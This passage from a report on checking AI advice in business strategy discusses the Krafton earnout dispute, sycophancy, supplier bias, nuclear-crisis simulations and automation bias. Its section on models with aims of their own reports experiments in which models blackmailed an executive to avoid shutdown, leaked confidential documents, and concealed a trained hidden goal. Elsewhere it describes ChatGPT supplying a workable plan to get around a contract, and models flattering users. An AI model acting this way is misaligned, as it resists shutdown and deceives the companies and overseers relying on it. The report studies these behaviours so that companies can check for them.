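The two sides settled instead. On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the dismissals, Krafton announced that the sellers had withdrawn the lawsuit by agreement. Holt (2026), in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, reported that the settlement ended all pending proceedings, included bonuses for the studio's staff and provided for Gill to leave again. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, reported that Krafton did not disclose the terms. The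 second phase therefore appears to have ended without a ruling, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the $250 million Krafton paid.

### Where a review could have stopped the plan

Krafton had several chances to stop, and most of them required no knowledge of AI.

| Time | What a reviewer could have seen | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | The earnout forecast, and new objections to releasing the game | Would we still want a delay if no earnout were due? |
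| 2 June | Park's warning, and the control clause she sent Kim the same day | Who outside this dispute has to agree before we continue? |
| Early June | A plan to lock the studio out of its publishing account | Does the contract let us do this? |
| Before 12 June | A draft public message about the founders | Have the founders confirmed that this is true? |
| 27 June to 1 July | Draft termination letters | Is this the real reason, and does it meet the contract's definition of cause? |

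The no-deal plan was probably the best place to intervene. Under the plan, Krafton was to take control of publishing, but the contract gave that control to the people Krafton wanted to remove. A reviewer with only those two documents would have seen the conflict in a few minutes, before Krafton had locked anyone out or published anything false.

Several people at Krafton saw problems. Park put her concerns in writing. Oliveira shared suspicions with a colleague rather than with someone who could act on them. Krafton's legal department was also involved, but its recorded work in June included the letter to the founders and material for the company's defence. The judgment does not mention anyone with authority over Kim examining the plan, and everyone who knew about it seems to have been helping him or working under him.

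Testing the chatbot's accuracy would not have helped. Park and ChatGPT had both given Kim broadly correct warnings, since Krafton did face a lawsuit and bad publicity, and the earnout did prove difficult to cancel. If Krafton had tested ChatGPT beforehand on earnout contracts, a warning like the one it gave Kim would have passed. The trouble came when Kim asked how to proceed without the sellers' agreement, and ChatGPT gave him a workable plan.

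The plan arguably did serve Krafton, since its shareholders would have been better off without a $191.8 million bill for a studio worth half as much to the group. Companies do sometimes decide that breaking a contract and paying damages will cost less than keeping it. But a board can only make that decision properly if someone tells it that the plan would break a contract and estimates the damages and the effect on future deals. Krafton instead presented the plan as concern about the quality of a game. Kim's reputation was also at stake, so he was badly placed to judge whether the plan was good for the company.

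Kim wanted to avoid the payment before he asked ChatGPT, and a determined executive can find a human adviser to write an aggressive plan, so ChatGPT's part in this is easy to overstate. We cannot know from the judgment what he would have done without a chatbot. But a human adviser might have asked to see the contract, refused the work or told someone else, and any of these would have given Krafton another chance to stop.

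### Delegation and dishonesty

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave less honestly when a machine does the work. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues asked participants to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Other participants had a machine do the reporting and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy. Of these, 12% to 16% chose complete accuracy.

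The likely explanation is that setting a goal lets people profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it. An executive who asks for "options to reduce our earnout exposure" is in a similar position. The request sounds neutral, but the assistant works out that the company could seize a publishing account.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than the human agents did. Adding an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task alongside the user's request worked better than general reminders to behave ethically.

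The participants delegated an action for small sums of money. The effect may be weaker for executives who receive advice, because they still have to act on it themselves, in front of colleagues and at some risk to their careers. It could also be stronger, because the sums are much larger and executives can later attribute the plan to the analysis.

A reviewer can look for this in the request itself. The warning sign is a request that specifies a result but leaves out the limits, particularly when the person asking stands to gain. The reviewer needs the whole conversation, because a plan pasted into a board paper does not show what someone asked for, or how many times they rephrased the question before the assistant gave them what they wanted.

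### A model that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a different problem, because the person asking may have good intentions. A chief executive who honestly wants to know whether to enter a new market may mention that she is excited about it, and the assistant may then find more reasons in favour than it otherwise would. Such advice serves her wish to be right instead of the company's interest in a good decision.

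*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, compared how 11 leading AI models and people responded to descriptions of things that users had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

In two experiments with 1,604 participants, the team also found that people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. A company therefore cannot rely on its executives to complain about a sycophantic assistant, since they may well prefer it.

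These were personal quarrels, and a question about a factory closure may produce less flattery than one about a falling-out with a friend. The closest business evidence is Hu and Zhao's finding that even an analyst's false rating could sway a model. But this may reflect deference to an apparent expert, which is not quite the same as telling users what they want to hear.

Flattery can also appear suddenly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days because users found that it praised almost anything they proposed. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. A company that tested its assistant for flattery in March would have had out-of-date results by the end of April.

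The Krafton case is better described as compliance than as sycophancy. The chatbot's one early answer on record was unwelcome, and Kim complained about it. The chatbot later helped him do what he wanted, but a model trained never to flatter anyone could have written the same no-deal plan.

A company can test for sycophancy by changing only the preference of the person asking. It takes a set of real or realistic decisions and writes two versions of each question. In one, the executive is inclined to close the factory, and in the other she is inclined to keep it. Everything else stays the same, and each version goes into a new conversation. The effect of her preference is:

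sycophancy gap = share of "close" answers when she favours closing − share of "close" answers when she favours keeping

Suppose the company tries this on 30 invented factory cases. The assistant recommends closing the factory in 24 of them when the executive favours closing it, and in 9 when she favours keeping it open. The gap is 80% minus 30%, or 50 percentage points. An assistant that ignored her preference would have a gap close to zero, whether it usually recommended closing factories or keeping them open.

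Both versions should state that her preference rests only on the attached documents. Otherwise the assistant might reasonably treat her preference as a sign that she has other information. The company should also count the serious objections in each answer, because an assistant can keep the same recommendation and still please the user by leaving out the risks.

### The supplier's interests

The suppliers of AI models choose the training material, the background instructions and the behaviour to reward. If people return to a model that flatters them, as Cheng and Lee's participants said they would, a supplier that depends on subscriptions has a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery.

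The clearest public example of a supplier's opinions affecting answers came in July 2025. Users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked up what the company or Musk had said so that it could match them. xAI then changed the model's instructions. Users could see the fault because Grok displayed its searches, but they would have had no such sign if the same preference had come from training.

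Those questions were about politics. The closest evidence for business advice is the bias towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found. This bias suits companies that sell AI, but a model could learn it from enthusiastic writing about AI on the internet without any supplier intending it.

Differences between suppliers also don't prove that advice serves the wrong aim. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave different forecasts for Chinese companies, but missing news explained the gap better than national loyalty did.

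A reviewer usually cannot find out why a model favours an option, but only needs to identify the decisions in which the model's supplier has a stake. These include choosing an AI provider, replacing staff with AI, lobbying on AI regulation, and competing with the supplier or one of its major investors. For these decisions, the company can swap the supplier's name with a competitor's and see whether the recommendation changes. It should also get at least one opinion from someone who does not sell AI.

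Suppliers' safety rules can also affect advice. A tobacco company or an arms manufacturer might receive more cautious recommendations than a furniture maker with the same finances. Some directors would welcome the caution, but they should know whether it comes from the facts of their case or from a rule the supplier applies to the whole industry.

### Models with aims of their own

Researchers have also tested whether a model will work against the organisation that uses it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 report from the AI developer Anthropic, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several suppliers in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

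In another scenario, closer to strategy, the researchers gave the model a goal, and the company's leaders then changed direction in a way that conflicted with it. Some models leaked confidential documents to an outsider who shared their original goal, even when nobody had threatened to replace the models. Direct instructions against such behavior made it less common but did not eliminate it.

The researchers designed these scenarios to leave the model few other ways of pursuing its goal, so the rates are not estimates of how often this happens in an ordinary office. The suppliers have since replaced the models. But the results show that a model can put its original instructions ahead of the current wishes of the company using it, which is a concern for a company that changes its strategy.

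It is less clear how far such experiments apply to advice. These models were agents that could send emails without approval. An assistant that only answers questions cannot leak a document or blackmail anyone, and an executive has to accept its recommendation before anything happens. Dramatic misconduct is therefore less likely, but the assistant could still omit an option, exaggerate a risk or choose a flattering comparison, and each would look like an ordinary error of judgement. A reviewer can learn very little about these subtler kinds of misconduct from a test that counts blackmail attempts.

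A model's hidden aim is also hard to find just by questioning it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, another 2025 study from Anthropic, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed; it could only question the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. A company that uses a commercial chatbot is in roughly the same position as the fourth team, and its internal auditors probably know less about language models than that team did.

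The company can still check a model's advice on decisions in which the model might have a stake. It could ask its AI assistant whether to replace the assistant, then ask the same question about its payroll software, giving the same costs and fault rates. If the assistant regularly recommends keeping itself but replacing the payroll software, the company should not use it for decisions about the assistant's future. The pattern might come from training texts that are enthusiastic about AI rather than from any wish to survive, but the advice would be unreliable in either case.

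For now, we would put much less effort into looking for hidden aims in a chatbot's strategic advice than into examining what executives ask it for. That should change if the company lets the system act on its own recommendations, because the experiments with agents then apply much more directly.

### Checks on the aim

The easiest check is to write down the aim and the obligations before anyone asks the AI for advice. One page is enough. Krafton might have written that it wanted to reduce the cost of the earnout by agreement, that Gill and the founders controlled the release of games, that it could dismiss them only for defined misconduct, and that Kim had led the acquisition and might want to protect his reputation. The company should include the aim and obligations in its request, with a direct instruction not to propose anything that breaches them. Köbis and Rahwan's experiments suggest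 that a specific ban like this has more effect than a general appeal to ethics.

The person who wants the advice should not write this page alone, because he or she may leave out the obligation that causes the most trouble. Someone who knows the contract should read the page and add what is missing. Executives also have to write the page before they see a plan, because if they already like a plan, they may describe the obligations in a way that fits it.

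It also helps to have someone with the opposite interest ask the assistant about the same situation. At Krafton, that person could have asked what the studio's managers should do if their parent company tried to delay a game to avoid paying them. The assistant would probably have pointed to the control clause and the limits on dismissal, and perhaps told the managers to keep evidence of Krafton's motives. The recommendations will naturally differ, so the reviewer should compare the facts and obligations in each answer. Any that appear only in the opponent's version need an explanation before the plan goes further.

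Krafton already had someone suited to arguing the opposite case, since Park's job included acting as the studio's "advocate" inside the group. Her warning of 2 June shows she could see how the dispute would look from the other side. But she could not insist on an answer, and Kim could continue without her agreement. Anyone in that role needs the right to take their case to a person who can stop the plan, such as the chair of the audit committee.

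The company can also put the same request to models from different suppliers, in new conversations and with the same documents. If one model recommends its own supplier's products and the others do not, the reviewer has reason to investigate. Agreement is less informative, because many models share the same biases. This check would have helped little at Krafton, because three chatbots given the same request for a no-deal strategy might have produced similar plans. Kim could then have told his colleagues that all three agreed.

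All of these checks depend on seeing what the executive asked the AI. For major decisions, a company should require executives to use an account that keeps the full conversation and doesn't let the user delete it. This will not catch an executive who uses a personal phone, but colleagues can ask for the conversation when an unusually detailed plan arrives overnight without one.

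## Catastrophic error and decisions that cannot be undone

An assistant with no bias and the right aim can still make a mistake that ruins the company. Average accuracy is a reasonable way to judge advice on ordinary decisions. If an assistant orders too many umbrellas for a shop, the manager sees the unsold stock and orders fewer next time.

However, an average can hide one enormous loss. Suppose one assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong, at a cost of £10,000 each. Another also makes 1,000 and gets only one wrong, but that error costs £50 million and bankrupts the company. A company that chose by accuracy would pick the second assistant, which is 99.9% accurate compared with 90% for the first, and would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

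### What a clean test record can rule out

A company can test for ruinous advice by inventing cases and counting the answers that would have destroyed the company. Suppose it tries 300 cases and finds no such answers. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder aimed mainly at surgeons, warns against treating a technique as safe because no failures have been seen. It recommends a rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley for estimating the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run of cases without failures.

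Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains where the rule comes from. If each case has a chance p of producing ruinous advice, the chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%.

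The risk of at least one failure grows with the number of decisions a company makes. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 50 decisions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of at least one failure in 50 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
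| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. An assistant that passed 300 tests might fail once in 100,000 decisions, but 300 tests are too few to reliably distinguish it from one that fails once in 100. If the assistant fails a test and the company fixes it, the count restarts, because the earlier clean results came from the old version.

### Why strategic decisions are harder to test

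The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. As with the paired cases in the reversed-facts test, near-copies add little evidence, so 300 tests made by rewording 30 situations may provide only about as much as 30 independent tests, which raises the limit to about 10%. Real decisions are connected too. An assistant that misreads the terms of the company's main loan may give bad advice on a takeover, a dividend and a factory in the same month.

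The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the decisions the company will face. People write test cases about disasters they can imagine, but the dangerous case may combine facts that nobody thought to put together. Test cases tend to include all the relevant facts, but in a real decision the crucial one may be missing from the documents. A rival can also respond to a strategy in a way that no test case covers.

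The tester also has to recognise ruinous advice. A recommendation to sell the largest division may take five years to prove disastrous, and experts may disagree about it until then, so some of the 300 "clean" results could be mistakes the tester missed.

Testing is still worth doing because a single ruinous answer is enough to show a problem. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a language model's failures in military uses, but that neither wargames nor ordinary benchmarks can establish that the model is safe for decisions with serious consequences. He wants safety to be established through a safety case, a reasoned argument for a particular use that outsiders can audit.

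### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence on how language models handle potentially ruinous decisions comes from simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, though the models rarely used nuclear weapons.

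A more recent experiment produced far more nuclear use. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with six games for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

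At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller battlefield kind, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a full strategic strike. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

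Deadlines seemed to increase escalation a great deal. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for recommendations instead of having them play leaders. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Recommendations to actually use the weapons made up less than 2% of each model's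 answers.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, which matters to anyone who relies on a single answer. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

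Payne's 95% and Jensen and colleagues' 2% are closer than they look, because Payne counted whole games rather than single choices. His games averaged about 16 turns, and two players made a choice in each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The design of the games probably explains much of the remaining gap. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let models set their own agendas and describe their moves freely, and the models twice found a way out of a border crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were launched only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot identify the cause.

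*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar framing effect in a simulated dispute over Greenland. The escalation rate across eight models rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the scenario emphasised coercion.

There are good reasons not to read these rates as forecasts. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the suppliers' top models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. They also expect systems trained on a literature full of threats and deterrence to escalate. Jensen and colleagues' questions allowed no negotiation or requests for more information, and no human experts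 answered them for comparison.

In the simulation closest to business, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026, *LLMs as Strategic Actors*) gave six models the same briefings and choices as teams of graduate students in four crisis exercises. Models and students agreed most in an exercise about a wildfire in the United States, whose players included Amazon, a power utility and relief agencies. In the exercises with two rounds, the models matched the students' choices less often as events developed, falling from 25% to 54% of the time in the first round to 16% to 33% in the second. But the students were not crisis experts, so choices that differed from theirs were not necessarily worse.

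A company can use these results to design its own tests. It can describe a product recall or a cash shortage to its assistant, varying whether there is a deadline and whether the aim is to protect customers or to win the dispute, and run each version several times. If adding a deadline is enough to make the advice drastic, the company should not rely on that assistant in an emergency.

### When many organisations make the same mistake

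A company's review of its own decisions cannot show what happens if its competitors receive the same bad advice. Suppose ten firms supply a hospital drug, and each asks an AI assistant how much stock to hold. Each assistant has a 1% chance of recommending far too little. If the assistants err independently, the chance that all ten firms run short is one in 100 billion billion. If they are all the same model and always err together, it is one in 100. Each firm's own risk is 1% in both cases, but when the assistants err together, hospitals cannot turn to another supplier.

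Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the main theoretical result, which Kleinberg and Raghavan published in 2021. A shared decision rule can look like the best choice for each organisation, yet leave society worse off than less accurate rules that fail independently.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) provides a measurement. The researchers gave 50 questions to groups of ten AI agents and compared which ones each agent got wrong. Among agents running on the same model, the average correlation between errors was 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is:

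N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. A market of ten agents scored 67.6%, no better than the 70.2% a single agent scored. A company that asks one model ten times, or asks ten agents built on it, may therefore be wrong to treat their agreement as ten independent opinions.

The evidence on models from different suppliers is less clear. Romasanta and colleagues found that most models leaned the same way on strategy. In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, agreement among the models was only slightly higher than agreement among the models and students together. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of 28 pairs of models on escalation, but none on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no.

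That near-unanimity may just mean that the question was easy. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much independent models ought to agree, and on which questions. For catastrophic error, the relevant questions are high-stakes ones where the common answer is wrong, and there is very little published data on them.

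Financial authorities have concentrated on shared suppliers. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, examined financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI providers and how hard those would be to replace. Its full report lists market correlations, which can arise when firms trade the same way at the same time, among the weaknesses that authorities find particularly difficult to monitor. In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter, mainly about cyberattacks, in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial institutions to ensure that their critical outside providers are resilient. He also warned that optimism about AI could amplify a fall in the markets, but this concerns investors' enthusiasm for AI rather than advice from it.

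Canadian regulators used the global IT outage of July 2024 as a case study in dependence on a few suppliers, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. The outage caused about $5.4 billion in losses. Unlike an outage, which is noticed immediately, bad advice given to a whole industry could go unnoticed until all the firms had acted on it.

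Competitors usually cannot compare strategies to check whether they are all making the same decision, because competition law limits what they may share. A regulator could ask them about their strategies privately. A company on its own can still consider what would happen if every rival made the same decision, and treat the decision as more dangerous if the result would be a shortage or a panic.

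### Sorting decisions by their worst outcome

If testing cannot show that catastrophic errors are rare enough, the company has to base how much it checks a decision on the damage a mistake could do. Banks already do something similar when they rank models by materiality, which is roughly how much depends on them. The tiers below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Tier | Worst credible loss to the organisation | Worst credible harm to outsiders | Can it undo the decision in time? | Checks |
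|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A small part of a year's profit | Inconvenience | Yes, within days or weeks | Decision owner checks the main facts and watches the result |
| Serious | Large, but it would survive | Financial losses it could repay | Partly, over months | Staged commitment, stopping conditions, and a second person who checks the source documents |
| Potentially catastrophic | Could end the organisation | Death, serious injury or lasting damage | No, or only after the harm | All the checks for serious decisions, an independent analysis made without AI, and a required second approval |

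The worse of the two kinds of harm decides the tier. Reversibility settles borderline cases, so a decision that risks a large loss can move down a tier if the company could stop the loss within a day. A trivial decision stays routine even if nobody can undo it. "Credible" means someone who knows the business can describe the steps from the decision to the loss, because otherwise an overly cautious reviewer could link any decision to bankruptcy.

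Staged commitment means starting with a step that is small, reversible and informative. Some first steps only look small. For example, announcing that a site may close can make its best engineers leave, and cancelling the closure will not bring them back.

Stopping conditions specify a measurement, a limit and a person with the power to stop the plan. The company should agree on them before it begins, because people who have already spent money on a plan tend to find reasons to continue. The company also needs to know that stopping halfway is safe.

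A qualified person does the analysis without AI, working from the original documents and writing down a conclusion before seeing the assistant's. A second model is a weaker check because its errors may match the first one's. A person who starts from the assistant's summary is also a weaker check, because the summary may have left out the fact that matters. The second approval should come from someone who did not ask for the advice, has read the independent analysis and can refuse.

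The assistant should not choose the tier. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes tests of when models decide for themselves and when they pass the decision to a person. The models differed widely in this, and they misjudged their own accuracy. Sometimes one version of a model overestimated its accuracy while a larger or smaller version underestimated it. Telling the models the costs and giving them more time to reason brought them close to the best policy. But the tests used yes-or-no predictions with known costs, whereas in a strategic decision the cost of an error is often the most disputed figure.

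Even a rough estimate shows why the top tier needs a review every time. A review pays for itself when:

chance of error × chance that the review catches it × loss > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs £50,000 and would catch half of all errors, and an error would cost £500 million. The review is worth paying for if the chance of error is above 0.02%. A company would need about 15,000 tests in a row without an error to show that the chance was lower than that.

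### A price change and a plant closure

A hypothetical chain of garden centres asks its AI assistant whether to raise the price of a bag of compost from £10 to £10.80. Each bag costs the chain £6, so its profit per bag would rise from £4 to £4.80. The assistant recommends the increase. The decision is routine. If the advice is wrong, the chain loses some sales for a few weeks and then restores the old price, and customers can buy compost elsewhere.

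The manager checks the £6 cost and tries the new price in four shops for two weeks. The manager decides in advance to restore the old price if sales fall by more than a sixth, because the chain would then be worse off (4 ÷ 4.80 is about 83%). An independent analysis would cost more than the mistake. But a price change can belong in a higher tier, for instance if the product is a medicine with no substitute or a contract fixes the new price for three years.

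A hypothetical chemicals company asks an AI assistant whether to close an old plant that makes chlorine for drinking water. The assistant recommends closing it in March, which would save £12 million a year, and reports that three other producers could supply the waterworks. If they could not, two million people might not have safe water. The company could not reopen the plant quickly, because its operators would have found other jobs and its permit would have lapsed. Closing the plant could therefore be catastrophic, even though the saving is modest and the assistant's reasoning may be sound.

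- **Staged commitment:** the plant stops production but stays ready to restart for six months, with its operators and permit in place, while the waterworks buy from the other producers.
- **Stopping conditions:** the plant restarts if any waterworks has less than ten days' supply or a new supplier misses two deliveries. The head of operations can order this without asking the board.
- **Analysis without AI:** an engineer who has not seen the recommendation telephones the three producers. Two of them are also planning to close plants, perhaps after similar advice, and neither has announced it.
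- **Second approval:** a director with no bonus tied to the saving reads the engineer's analysis and must agree before the company dismantles anything.

The telephone calls matter most here. The assistant used published capacity figures, which were correct when it read them, and a second model would probably have used the same ones.

### The cost of delay and of refusing good advice

Keeping the chlorine plant ready delays up to £6 million of savings, half a year's worth, and adds standby costs. That seems reasonable if the alternative is risking the water supply. But suppose the engineer also finds a corroded tank that could leak into the neighbouring streets. Waiting could then be catastrophic too, and the company should drain the tank at once while it arranges other supplies. The decision owner has to assign a tier to refusing or postponing the advice as well as to following it.

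In some emergencies there is no time for a full review. The small bank facing rumours about its cash has perhaps an hour to respond, and a mandatory two-week analysis would keep it silent while depositors withdrew their money. But one person can check the reserves figure against the accounts in ten minutes, and the bank can agree in advance who does this, who gives the second approval and which statements it may issue.

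Reviewers also reject good advice. Suppose a company receives 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are badly wrong. Its reviewers catch eight of those but also reject 5% of the 990 sound ones, or about 50. If a bad recommendation would cost £100 million and a good one is worth £1 million, the reviewers save the company £800 million and lose it £50 million. For routine decisions, where a bad recommendation might cost £200,000 and a good one might be worth £100,000, they save £1.6 million and lose £5 million, so the same check loses money even before counting the reviewers' time.

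Reviewers will probably refuse too often if their employer judges them only by disasters. Everyone hears when a plan the reviewers approved fails, but the profit lost by refusing a good plan never appears in the accounts. A company can partly correct this by recording each refused recommendation and the reasons for refusing it, then checking a year later how any competitor that took the refused course has fared. This works better for a new product than for a plant closure, where a competitor may have gone ahead with an equally flawed plan and been lucky.

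## Whether senior people catch faulty AI advice

Every check on a serious decision ultimately depends on a person noticing what is wrong with the AI's advice, and people often fail to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. Psychologists studied it in pilots and doctors long before chatbots existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

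A director who approves a takeover because the AI misread a balance sheet makes an error of commission. If the AI leaves out a lawsuit against the target company and the director does not think to ask about it, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to avoid because the AI's advice contains no false statement to catch.

Few researchers have tested senior executives themselves. Most of the evidence comes from consultants, doctors and members of the public, who may behave differently.

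### The Nvidia forecasts

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article for *Harvard Business Review*, reports the best-known test on business leaders. About 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Each participant saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast what the price would be in one month. The researchers then split the participants at random. Some discussed the forecast in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

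Those who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while discussion had made the other group's forecasts significantly more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, and the people in the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers treat using decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

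The effect on optimism is fairly convincing, because the split was random and the two groups started with similar expectations. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone was forecasting the same share. If Nvidia had had a very good month, the same $5.11 might have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. Decimals are also a doubtful measure of confidence, since a participant may have copied ChatGPT's figure. The version of ChatGPT they used had no live market data, and a tool with current news might have had a different effect.

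The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without ChatGPT or colleagues. Some of the gap may have arisen because ChatGPT users didn't talk with cautious colleagues, rather than because of anything ChatGPT wrote.

Nobody seems to have published a replication. The executives' shift towards optimism fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that language models expect recent trends in share prices to continue. But *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts’ optimistic biases?* reports that ChatGPT corrected analysts' optimism in forecasts of the performance of large Chinese companies. It is safer to conclude that executives moved towards the tool's answer than that AI makes them optimistic.

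### Wrong answers in the laboratory

The executives could not have recognised a wrong forecast, because nobody yet knew the right one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) used questions with known answers about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Their chosen model almost always got these questions wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

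In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, they declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it. When the researchers also measured confidence, access to AI raised it from about 30 points to 76, although the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, but they still hardly ever declined. The effect was just as large when the AI's answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

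Film trivia is very different from strategy, and the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong. But the drop in "I don't know" answers matters for boards, since the right decision is often to wait for more information. A director who would have asked for another month's work may feel ready to vote after reading a confident answer.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results by Shaw and Nave. In three experiments, 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Their scores improved when the advice was accurate but fell below those of people without AI when it was faulty. Consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer.

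Experts doing their own work seem to resist faulty AI advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI tool. In 67 of the 560 assessments with the tool, they switched to its side of an important threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the experts probably accepted a larger share of the tool's wrong advice, because the 560 probably include many assessments in which the tool was right or agreed with the expert.

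*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier research. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine that found bias used online workers with no stake in the result.

Executives fall somewhere in between. They know the business and have a great deal at stake, which should help them catch faulty advice. But strategy is mostly about predicting the future, and the survey suggests that the difficulty of prediction makes automation bias worse. A director who doubts an AI's forecast cannot check it against next year's market the way a pathologist can recheck a slide.

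### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who rejects an AI recommendation may be wrong. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The campaigns were still running, so nobody could know the answers. The managers and investors had the same information as the models.

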